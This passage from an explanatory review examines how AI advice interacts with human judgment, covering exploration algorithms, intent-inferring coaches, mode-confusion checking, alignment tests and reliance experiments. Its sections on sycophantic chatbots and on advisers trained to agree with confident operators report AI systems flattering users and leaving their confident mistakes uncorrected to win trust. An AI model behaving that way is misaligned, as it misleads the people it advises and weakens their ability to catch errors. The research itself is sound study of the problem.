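Some strategies differ mainly in how they balance competing aims. The MAHALO researchers examined one such balance by comparing the separation a controller usually left between aircraft with the separation the software aimed for. They could measure separation directly, but researchers often have to estimate how a person balances competing aims by fitting a model to her choices.

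*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) did this for the balance between exploring unfamiliar options and exploiting the best one found so far. The 587 people in the analysis made 70 choices per task among ten boxes, each of which gave a number of points that varied around its own fixed average. They completed three tasks alone. In three further tasks, most of them saw a recommendation before each choice, while a control group continued alone.

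The recommendations came from an algorithm that estimated the average payoff of each box and how uncertain that estimate was. It recommended the box with the highest score:

score = estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty

The number φ (phi) determines how much the algorithm favours boxes it knows little about. Suppose it has seen three results from box A, which it now estimates at 58 points with an uncertainty of 5. It has seen none from box B, so it starts from an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. The researchers used three values of φ, which would lead to these scores:

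| Version | φ | Score for box A | Score for box B | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 0.4 | 60 | 54 | A |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 65 | 64 | A |
| Explorative | 3.3 | 74.5 | 83 | B |

In simulations, all three versions earned about 61 or 62 points per choice, so they differed in style much more than in quality.

To estimate how much each person explored, the researchers fitted a model to the choices that person made alone. The model used the same kind of formula as the Michigan robot's model of its players, extended to ten boxes. Its parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the box with the highest score. The researchers fitted the same model to the algorithm's recommendations and compared the two β values. In the control group, people's β values from the first three tasks and the last three had a correlation of 0.74, so this tendency was fairly stable.

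| Advice | Choices that matched it, out of 70 | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 57 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 54 | 60.8 |
| Explorative | 35 | 60.0 |
| None | | 58.9 |

The paper's results table gives the matches as counts, but a figure caption labels them as percentages. Either way, people followed the explorative version much less than the other two (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The exploitative and balanced versions also significantly improved people's earnings.

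People didn't follow the advice more when the algorithm's strategy was similar to their own. When the algorithm explored more than the person did, the person's choices matched its advice less often as the gap widened. When the person explored more than the algorithm, a wider gap made little difference. People were most inclined to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did and therefore gave more consistent recommendations. Bao and colleagues suggest that people may take consistent advice as a sign of expertise. These results are evidence against the idea that an adviser should always copy its user's style.

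But "similar" here means only that the person and the algorithm had a similar β. The algorithms differed in how deliberately they sought out unfamiliar boxes, whereas the participants rarely sought them out and differed mainly in how randomly they switched. A person who switched haphazardly could therefore have the same β as an algorithm that explored unfamiliar boxes methodically. The study shows that matching β didn't help, but not whether matching the underlying strategy would.

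Bao and colleagues also tried to separate choices caused by the advice from choices people would have made anyway. They used each person's β from the first three tasks to estimate how many points a recommendation added to the appeal of a box. If someone picks the recommended one of two equally good boxes 90% of the time, the estimate is 2.2 points for a β of 1 but 11 points for a β of 0.2. People with a lower β, whose choices are more erratic, therefore get a higher score for the same behaviour, which may exaggerate how much more they were influenced. Counting matches between choices and advice avoids this problem, but the count includes choices that people would have made without advice.

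Another complication is that the algorithm learned only from the boxes people chose. If someone ignored its advice to try an unfamiliar box, its estimate for that box stayed uncertain and it was likely to recommend the box again. Its advice therefore seemed more explorative to the people who were least willing to explore. The researchers checked this by simulating the advice each person would have received if they had always followed it, and found a similar relationship between exploration and following. A machine that learns from its user's decisions can appear to diverge from the user partly because the user rejects its advice.

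### Inferring plans during the task

Comparing traces or settings requires many completed decisions, so it can't warn an operator that she and a teammate are about to work against each other. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built an AI coach that tries to detect such conflicts in time to fix them. They designed it for teams of people, but it can also coach a person working with a robot, which is the setting they tested.

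In one of the two games, the person and the robot carry three boxes to a truck. Each box takes both of them to lift, but they can't communicate and can see only what is nearby. They waste time if they head for different boxes. In the other game, a police car and a fire engine have to rescue seven people from a flood. The two vehicles need to work together at one site and are better off splitting up at others.

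To train the coach, 40 people played both games and reported which box or site they were heading for. The researchers used 30% of these reports, together with records of every move, to model how a player's intention affects her actions and changes over time. The coach can then use Bayes' rule to infer intentions from actions, much as the Michigan robot inferred its players' goals. Unlike those goals, an intention can change from one move to the next, so the coach has to keep updating its estimate.

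The coach then predicts how well the team will do with its current intentions and with the best combination of intentions. It intervenes if:

predicted score with the best plan − predicted score with current plans > cost + threshold

In the box game, the penalty for an interruption was one time step and the threshold was five, so the coach interrupted only if it estimated that this would save the team more than six steps. It paused the game and suggested a plan, which the player could ignore.

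The researchers tested the coach with 60 new people, half of whom received coaching. In the box game, the average score after subtracting the penalty for interruptions was 90.8 with coaching and 78.6 without it (p < 0.001). In the flood game, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 people, and the others rescued 5.3 (p < 0.01). The coach intervened an average of 3.9 times in the box game, where people gave it an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and 2.3 times in the flood game, where they gave it 3.3.

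These p-values are probably too low. With 30 people per group, an ordinary t-test on the published averages and spreads would give p-values of about 0.007 and 0.06, so the researchers seem to have counted each person's three rounds as independent results. The improvement is still convincing in the box game, but less so in the flood game.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from detecting divergent plans. Unlike the players, the coach could see the whole map, so its suggestions might have helped even if given at random moments. The researchers could test this with a second coach that gave the same kind of suggestions without inferring anyone's intentions.

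The results also don't show how often the coach inferred intentions correctly. The researchers instead gave their model an intention and checked whether it completed the matching part of the task, which it did 79% of the time in the box game and 58% in the flood game. In most failures, it completed nothing within the time limit.

A coach of this kind can recognise only the intentions its designers have listed, so it will misclassify a player's unlisted plan as one of those. The list is short for a task with three boxes and a truck. But an air traffic controller may be planning a sequence of instructions to several aircraft, and the software would need examples of such plans before it could recognise them.

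### Finding surprises before they happen

Operators and machines can also diverge because the operator is wrong about what the machine will do. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. A captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and set the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, he adjusted its rate of climb. The aircraft then climbed past 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 only after he intervened.

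The autopilot had a setting called altitude capture that, when armed, made the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen height. Shortly before that height, the autopilot automatically disarmed altitude capture and switched to a mode that levelled the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain changed the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling mode and left nothing to stop the climb.

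Rushby described both the autopilot and a pilot's plausible beliefs about it as state machines, which are lists of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. In the pilot's version, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot switches it off. A program then ran the two machines side by side through every possible sequence of events, a technique called model checking. It took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

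| Event | Does the pilot expect the aircraft to level off? | Will it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms altitude capture | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the chosen height | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot sets a rate of climb | Yes | No |

Other researchers had already found this flaw by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby checked the repaired design, the program found that switching to a mode that holds the current height would now disarm altitude capture without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected that, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling off, she would expect to have cancelled the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would continue it. He made one more change, and the program then found no discrepancies.

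Rushby also used the method to test a display. He added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether altitude capture is armed, and a light that shows whether it is. If she checked the light before each action, she could always predict what that action would do. Displays don't always provide enough information for this. Rushby mentions an autopilot, described by Degani and Heymann, whose pilots couldn't always predict the effects of their actions.

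Unlike a simulator trial, which can cover only a small share of the possible sequences of events, model checking covers all of them, but only for a simplified machine and a pilot with assumed beliefs. Rushby couldn't observe pilots' beliefs, so he used ones that seemed natural, and he suggests that training manuals could supply others. He also didn't know whether his description of the autopilot was accurate in detail. Model checking doesn't show how often a surprise will occur, or whether a busy pilot will overlook something she knows. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that such a proof applies to a suitably scaled model of the system.

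Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied the method to vehicles in *Finding Safety Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*. They found 23 transitions where three ambiguities in the specification allowed systems built to it to behave differently, and 52 where a system didn't properly communicate its state to the driver.

Software that recommends solutions to air traffic conflicts usually has far too many possible states to list. Designers could still check simpler properties, such as whether a controller can always tell if the software has accounted for a newly arrived aircraft.

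### Testing a machine's values

A machine may do what its operator expects today but have aims that would make it act differently in another situation. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a test that uses a few well-chosen questions to establish whether a machine's values are close enough to a person's.

They define "close enough" by results. A machine is aligned within a tolerance ε (epsilon) if, from every possible starting point:

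best achievable value − value the machine achieves ≤ ε

The test measures both values by the person's own standards. The machine doesn't need to share her values, because different values often lead to the same decisions. So, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the test doesn't require inferring the machine's values.

Suppose a controller cares about only two things, extra miles flown and the number of instructions she has to give. She would accept up to three extra miles to avoid one instruction. In the traffic her software will handle, the best decisions happen to be the same for anyone who puts this figure between 1.5 and 5 miles. Two questions can then show whether the software is aligned:

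| Question | Her answer | What the same answer from the software shows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 extra miles and one instruction, or 1 extra mile and three instructions? | 4 miles, one instruction | It would fly more than 1.5 miles to avoid an instruction |
| 11 extra miles and one instruction, or 1 extra mile and three instructions? | 1 mile, three instructions | It would fly less than 5 miles to avoid an instruction |

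Brown and colleagues prove that efficient tests like this exist if the machine always does what is best by its own values and those values are a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. Otherwise, such tests may not exist. If the software also took fuel prices into account and the controller hadn't thought to ask about them, it could answer both questions correctly and still act in ways she didn't expect.

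The test is also harder if the person can only watch what the machine does. Observing actions generally can't prove exact alignment, and even approximate confidence may take several observations in every situation. Good behaviour is weak evidence because a machine indifferent to every outcome might happen to behave well. However, Brown and colleagues show that if a machine reliably pursues its own values, a person who can design the test environments may need only two to check alignment across an unlimited family of environments.

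These results assume that the person's values are the correct standard and that she can state them or answer questions about them consistently. The machine therefore fails whenever it disagrees with her, even if she would change her mind after thinking about it.

### Which party is right?

Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, suggest changing an AI system's instructions, role and objectives to see whether a divergence from human strategies persists. If it does, it probably comes from the system's architecture or training, and if it disappears, it probably comes from how people have set the system up. They argue that designers should close some gaps, such as a medical system's failure to follow relevant evidence, but that others are worth studying because they reveal something about human reasoning.

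Knowing the cause of a divergence or which party is more consistent doesn't show whose strategy is better. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested AI models on eye charts whose symbols all faced the same way. One model gave every symbol on a chart the same direction 96% of the time but was right only 43% of the time. In the drilling experiment by Alyaev and colleagues, the automated system was perfectly consistent and outscored 28 of the 29 experts, but the two most consistent experts scored much lower than it did.

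Alyaev and colleagues could tell who had drilled the better well because they had created the rock layers and set the points for each metre. There is no such score when a controller and her software both propose safe solutions. Judging which solution is better requires deciding how many extra miles a wider separation is worth, and the controller and the software may make that trade-off differently.

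## Does advice that matches preferences lead to better decisions?

Advice can correct an operator's decision only if it differs from what she would have done. But when advice differs, experts spend time working out whether they or the software are right, as Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice*. An operator may also trust the software less after it contradicts her. Software that always agreed with her would avoid both problems, but it could not correct her mistakes.

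Matching advice to the operator's preferences can still improve decisions indirectly, if it makes the operator more willing to listen when the adviser disagrees. Experiments support part of this idea, but the evidence that matching leads to better decisions comes mostly from simulations. Agreement can also make people more confident in their mistakes.

### Judging an adviser by how often it agrees

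People often have to decide whether to rely on software before they know how accurate it is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people then judge its accuracy by how much it agrees with them. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and made a final one. Each person did this 30 times without learning which predictions were right.

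In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and at least 80% of them had agreed on each answer. The researchers created three models, which gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right 70% of the time. The models gave identical advice in the last ten cases, which people had felt unsure about, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier cases.

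People relied more on a model that had agreed with them more. The rate at which they switched to its advice was 0.49 standard deviations higher with the most agreeable model than with the least agreeable one (p = 0.004). People also thought the more agreeable models were more accurate, competent and reliable. With those models, they switched to correct advice more often (p = 0.005), but they also ended up agreeing with more of the wrong advice (p = 0.008).

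The majority was wrong in six of the 20 confident cases. The most agreeable model made the same six mistakes. The least agreeable model got those six cases right but made six mistakes where the majority was right, so the two models were equally accurate. People trusted the least agreeable model less, even though it was the only one of the two that could have corrected their confident mistakes.

Judging an adviser by agreement can still be sensible. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers, assuming that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes:

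agreement = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − accuracy)

Here α is how often the person is right when she feels confident, and accuracy is how often the model is right in the same cases. If α is 95%, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with her in 86% of cases, and one that is right 60% of the time agrees in 59%, so she can easily tell them apart. If α is only 70%, as it was for the majority in Lu and Yin's confident cases, the figures are 66% and 54%, and agreement is a much weaker guide to the model's accuracy.

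In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants the model's accuracy in the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants relied more on the model when its accuracy was 80% (p < 0.001), but how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect. In the 80% group, participants who had seen more agreement relied on the model slightly less, although this difference wasn't significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people may start to doubt themselves when an accurate model contradicts them.

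A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident people felt when the model agreed or disagreed with them. People relied on the model less when it contradicted their confident judgments, but only if it had otherwise agreed with them in confident cases. This result is weaker because the researchers had to exclude almost a quarter of the participants to make the groups' levels of agreement comparable.

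### A model of the trade-off

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model on these findings. In their model, an operator keeps her own choice when her confidence is above some threshold. Otherwise, she follows the AI with a probability equal to its agreement with her in confident cases:

reliance = 1 − disagreement

Her error rate in unconfident cases is then a mixture of the AI's error rate and her own:

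error = reliance × AI's error + (1 − reliance) × her own error

Substituting the first formula into the second gives:

error = AI's error + (her own error − AI's error) × disagreement

A designer can therefore help the user by making the AI more accurate when she is unsure or by making it agree with her more when she is confident. The larger the AI's advantage over her, the more she loses each time a disagreement leads her to ignore it.

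Suppose she is wrong in 40% of unconfident cases when she decides alone. The table compares four invented advisers.

| Adviser | Its error in unconfident cases | Its disagreement in confident cases | Her error in unconfident cases with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Agreeable | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Compromise | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Two models, one for each kind of case | 10% | 5% | 11.5% |

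The specialist model's advice has a 10% error rate, but the user follows only half of it and otherwise relies on her own judgment, which has a 40% error rate. Her overall error rate is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40, or 25%. She follows 95% of the agreeable model's advice, but that advice isn't much better than her own judgment. The compromise model does better than either because it is only a little less accurate than the specialist and she follows much more of its advice. Using two models works best because she sees the agreeable model's advice when she is confident and the specialist's when she isn't.

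Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single model can be best at both agreeing with confident operators and correcting unsure ones. Their proof covers simple models such as logistic regression, in which the same weights must handle both kinds of cases. It doesn't rule out a single large network that does both, since two models and a rule for choosing between them together form one larger model.

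A real system can't observe how confident the operator is, so Amin and colleagues propose showing the advice of whichever model is more confident in its prediction. They prove this works almost as well as knowing the operator's confidence, provided each model's confidence accurately reflects its reliability and the agreeable model is the more confident one whenever the operator is confident.

The case for compromise depends heavily on how much disagreement reduces reliance. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, actual agreement in confident cases rose from 44.6% with the lowest-agreement model to 90.2% with the highest-agreement model. The formula predicts that the switch rate would rise by about 46 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.49 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a percentage can't be much more than 50 points, so the increase was at most about 25 points.

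If reliance fell only half as fast in the invented example, the specialist and the compromise would both leave her with an error of 17.5%, so giving up accuracy for agreement would gain nothing. The trade might be even less worthwhile if operators knew how accurate the AI was, since agreement had no clear effect on reliance in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

### Gains in simulated teams

Amin and colleagues tested their approach on pictures of five kinds of everyday object and five breeds of dog. People are usually confident and accurate about the objects but struggle with the breeds. The researchers had 4,644 answers from real people about 500 of the pictures. They used agreement between people as a stand-in for confidence and trained a network to estimate it for the other pictures. They then tested the system only on simulated people, generating their answers from the recorded mistakes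 and using their own reliance model to determine when a simulated person followed the AI.

The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

| AI adviser | AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy of person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help unsure people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
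| Two models, showing the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model system raised team accuracy by 6.0 points over the standard AI and 4.2 points over the best single model. The simulated people were less accurate with the model trained only to agree with confident people than they were alone, because they also trusted its advice on dog breeds.

These gains are weak evidence about real operators. The simulation assumed that agreement increases reliance, so it couldn't test whether it does. The two-model system was also far more accurate than any of the single models, partly because the researchers had stopped each model's training early to leave room for people to contribute. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a better AI. Comparing the system with an equally accurate one that ignores what people think would test this. The two-model system was also more accurate alone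 than with its simulated users, who would have done best to follow it every time.

### Leaving confident mistakes uncorrected

The main objection to this approach is that an AI trained to agree with confident operators will repeat the mistakes they are confident about, and will gain their trust by leaving those mistakes uncorrected.

The best argument for matching advice to a confident operator's preferences is that she would ignore a correction anyway, and contradicting her would only make her less likely to listen in cases where the AI could help. The model of Amin and colleagues assumes that confident operators never change their minds, but real people sometimes do.

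Suppose an operator faces 100 confident and 100 unconfident cases, each with two possible answers. She is wrong in 30% of the confident cases and 40% of the unconfident ones. A frank adviser always gives its best answer, is wrong 10% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to hers. It contradicts her in 34 of the confident cases, correctly in 27 and wrongly in seven. By the formula above, this much disagreement leaves her with an error rate of 20.2% in the unconfident cases, compared with 11.5% with the two-model system, a difference of about nine mistakes.

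It can make up for this if she sometimes accepts its advice when she is confident. If she accepted it all 34 times it contradicted her, she would gain 20 correct decisions, so she would break even by accepting it about 44% of those times, regardless of whether it was right. (This ignores the few confident cases in which the two-model system also contradicts her.) In the study of human-like errors, people switched in 26% to 43% of disagreements, and confident people would probably switch less often. Given these numbers, the reply narrowly succeeds. It fails if she can tell good corrections from bad ones, or if confident mistakes are much more harmful than others, as they might be in air traffic control.

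The reply also depends on the AI not changing how confident the operator is. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 people who predicted others' incomes, making 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and another 40 alone. Their confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. An AI that confidently agrees with an operator might therefore lead her to stop listening in more cases.

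Lu and Yin suggest that the AI match people's judgments only where people are both confident and right, and explain its reasons when it contradicts a confident judgment. This avoids rewarding mistakes, but it requires a way to tell when people are likely to be wrong. Lu and Yin also warn that using knowledge of people's behaviour to nudge them into relying on AI blindly would be unethical and even dangerous.

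### Personalising to weaknesses instead of preferences

Wolczynski and colleagues propose a different kind of personalisation. Their adviser learns where a particular expert tends to be wrong, how confident she is and how likely she is to accept contradictory advice. It then speaks up only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the cost of her time. In simplified form, when there are two options:

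value of contradicting her = chance she accepts × (chance AI is right − chance she is right) × cost of a mistake − cost of her time

Suppose an AI disagrees with a user, and the AI has an 80% chance of being right while she has a 20% chance. Following its advice would then reduce her chance of a mistake by 60 percentage points. A mistake is as bad as losing ten minutes of work, and considering the advice takes two minutes. If she accepts such advice 40% of the time, contradicting her saves an average of 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 0.4 minutes. If she accepts it only 30% of the time, contradicting her loses an average of 0.2 minutes, so the AI should stay silent.

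The best adviser for her may therefore be one that is less accurate overall but good at the cases she finds difficult. Staying silent also has an advantage over agreeing with her mistakes, because it doesn't falsely confirm them. But if people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, a silent one won't earn their trust either.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the idea on real datasets with simulated experts. They report that their adviser added significantly more value than standard ones and otherwise avoided making decisions worse. As with the two-model system, the simulation relied on assumptions about how people respond to advice. A workplace would also need records of each expert's decisions, confidence and responses to build such an adviser.

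### Confidence that fits the operator's own

An AI can also align with a person's judgment without agreeing with it. Suppose a controller and a piece of software each estimate the chance of a storm. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) calls the software's confidence human-aligned if, as the controller would expect, storms are more common when both are more confident that one is coming. Otherwise, a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions, even if the software's estimates are right on average.

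Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They could change their guess after seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red. Three groups of about 100 players had the same AI, whose estimates were right on average. The researchers varied how well the estimates matched players' confidence between groups by controlling which cards the players saw.

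In the least aligned group, the visible cards tended to show too little red when the pile had more red than the AI estimated, and too much when it had less. For example, the AI might estimate 60% red for two piles that are actually 75% and 45% red. The first might look half red and the second mostly red. A player would then feel surer of red when it was less likely, so to use her impression properly, she would have to lower her estimate of red when a pile looked redder.

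When players' first guess was the worse bet, those in the two better-aligned groups chose the better bet in the end at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. One likely reason is that the AI's advice differed more from their first guesses. In the least aligned group, the visible cards moved players' impressions closer to the AI's estimate, so the AI often made the same mistakes they did. Aligning the AI's confidence in this sense can therefore make its advice match people's choices less.

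The researchers also tried to fix the least aligned AI by using data from 302 other players to adjust its estimate according to each player's confidence. This reduced the largest alignment error (the amount by which the chance of red could fall when both confidences rose) from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the better bet only about two percentage points more often. Players in the other groups benefited much more, but they had also seen different cards, so their results don't show how much a designer could gain by changing only the AI.

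Aligned confidence may also make it easier to learn when to follow an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider an operator who finds out the right answer after every decision. If she has four levels of confidence and the AI has 100, there are 400 combinations, and she may have to learn the best decision for each one. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each of her own levels, and should act whenever the AI's confidence is above the cut-off for her level.

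They measure the cost of learning by regret, which is how much worse she does in total than if she had known the best policy from the start. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, regret grows in proportion to:

- at least √(H × B × T) in the hardest cases without alignment
- at most √(H × T × log T) with perfect alignment

The number of AI confidence levels no longer matters in the second case. In tests on data from two earlier experiments, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when alignment was only approximate. The researchers didn't test whether people also learn faster.

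### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots can agree with people about almost anything, including matters where people will never find out who was right. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of the online forum disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

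In three experiments with a total of 2,405 people, some participants received sycophantic replies about a conflict with another person and others received critical ones. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

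| Experiment | Feeling in the right, compared with those who got criticism | Willingness to make amends, compared with those who got criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral reply (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from AI or a person (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

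All of these differences were significant (p < 0.001 after correcting for multiple tests). Neither a warmer style nor the supposed source of the reply significantly changed them. In the paper's 2025 preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They called the sycophantic AI objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

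However, the experiments compared agreement with disagreement, not flattery with honest advice. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened, even though some users may have been in the right. The experiments also had no group without an AI, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

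Even so, the experiments show that people can prefer and trust the adviser that leaves them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

Agreement can mislead even someone who doesn't want flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this can happen to a person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She tells a chatbot her theory, and it responds with examples that fit the theory instead of typical examples from the world. She treats them as independent evidence and becomes more confident in her theory.

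For example, suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule that picks numbers from 1 to 100. The rule picks any even number, but she suspects it picks only multiples of ten, and she considers the two rules equally likely. A sycophantic chatbot gives her 30, which fits her theory. Her rule allows ten numbers and the true rule allows 50, so 30 is five times as likely under her rule, and her confidence in it rises from 50% to 83%. A second multiple of ten would raise it to 96%. A chatbot that chose at random from the even numbers would have an 80% chance of disproving her theory with its first example. Every number the sycophantic chatbot gives her is correct, so checking the examples wouldn't reveal the problem.

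### When is matching harmless?

Matching advice to a person's preferences doesn't make decisions worse when several solutions are equally good. Suppose turning either of two aircraft would keep them apart with the same delay and workload. Advising the controller to turn the one she wouldn't have chosen can't improve her decision, and the slower responses to colleagues' solutions in the replay experiment suggest that it can waste her time.

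Software can match a user's preferences without making its advice much worse by finding all the solutions close to the best one, then recommending the one the user would prefer. Suppose the best safe turn adds 3.0 miles to a flight and the user's usual turn adds 3.2. Recommending the usual turn makes the flight only 0.2 miles longer than necessary. If the usual turn adds 6 miles, twice as many as the best turn, a different recommendation may be worth the time the user spends considering it. This approach only works if the software compares solutions on everything that matters. If it leaves out a third aircraft, for example, it may rate two turns as equally good when they aren't.

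Matching an operator's preferences can also be right when the operator is entitled to set the goal, such as how widely to separate aircraft, or how to weigh health against time in the Michigan search game. Advice that matches the operator's goals can still contradict their view of the facts, such as how close two aircraft will come, or of the best way to achieve those goals.

Most goals also affect people other than the operator, though. When controllers keep aircraft further apart, airlines pay for more fuel and passengers arrive later. An air traffic control organisation could reasonably set limits on separation and have the software match a controller's choice only within them. In the conflicts that people brought to the chatbots, the other person also had a stake in the outcome, but the chatbot had only the user's account.

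## How should a system present advice the operator would not have chosen?

Suppose an air traffic controller likes to leave about 8 miles between aircraft, and her software advises a turn that would leave 10.5. Both distances are safe. The software may be adding a needless detour, or it may be accounting for a third aircraft that she has overlooked. If it copied her preference, she would never find out about an aircraft she had missed. A designer might therefore leave the advice as it is and change how the software presents it.

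Researchers have tried letting people adjust the advice, comparing it with what they would probably have chosen, showing them the situation before the advice, withholding some of the advice, and asking about their preferences beforehand. They have also tried keeping the person's judgment separate from the machine's and combining the two afterwards. The design with the best evidence for raising acceptance is different from the one that most helps people notice errors.

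### Letting people adjust the advice

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. They told everyone that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, participants chose whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely on their own predictions. The model was chosen by 32% when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could change each one by up to 10 percentiles.

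A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control, but the amount hardly mattered. In both experiments, those who could adjust the predictions were also more accurate, because more of them used the model. Earlier research had found that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but a limit caps the damage:

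final error ≤ model's error + largest change allowed

If people can adjust a prediction by at most 2 percentiles, one that is off by 17.5 can't end up off by more than 19.5. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals, and added explanations. The model summed the separate effects of six factors, such as temperature and time of day. About half of the participants saw a graph of each effect before deciding whether to use the model. The option to change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003). The share was 63.9% with the graphs and 60.2% without them,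 a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.72).

The next table shows the average error of participants' final predictions, in bikes. It includes a third group, who saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked.

| | Without graphs | With graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't change predictions | 137 | 122 |
| Could change them by up to 50 | 113 | 106 |
| Could change them freely | 103 | 97 |

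Control reduced errors (p < 0.001). Errors were also lower with the graphs in every row, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so the graphs may have helped a little. Neither the graphs nor the control detectably changed the other's effect. The graphs described the model in general and gave no reasons for particular predictions. All six groups did worse than the model, whose average error was about 80 bikes.

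In the conditions that measured choice, people committed to a model before seeing any of its predictions. An operator usually decides about one advisory at a time, after seeing it. The experiments therefore suggest that being able to adjust advice would make her more willing to adopt a tool, but not that it would make her more willing to accept a particular advisory she disagreed with.

### Comparing the advice with the likely choice

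Most explanations give reasons for the recommended option. Someone who had a different option in mind may want to know why the recommended one is better than their own. A contrastive explanation answers that question by covering only the points where the two options differ.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with 628 online participants who chose exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates and noted that many people would choose resistance training. It explained that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would improve her flexibility more.

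To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a model on the unaided choices of other participants. They then compared the predicted choice with the recommendation on intensity, goals and preferences:

difference on a factor = weight × (fit of recommended exercise − fit of predicted choice)

The weights came from an exercise expert's rankings. The explanation leaves out any factor on which the two exercises fit equally well, because the difference is zero. A language model turned the remaining differences into prose.

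Participants made five decisions alone, 14 with help, and another five alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14.

| Help with the 14 decisions | Accuracy with help | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | | 32% |
| Advice with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Advice compared with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
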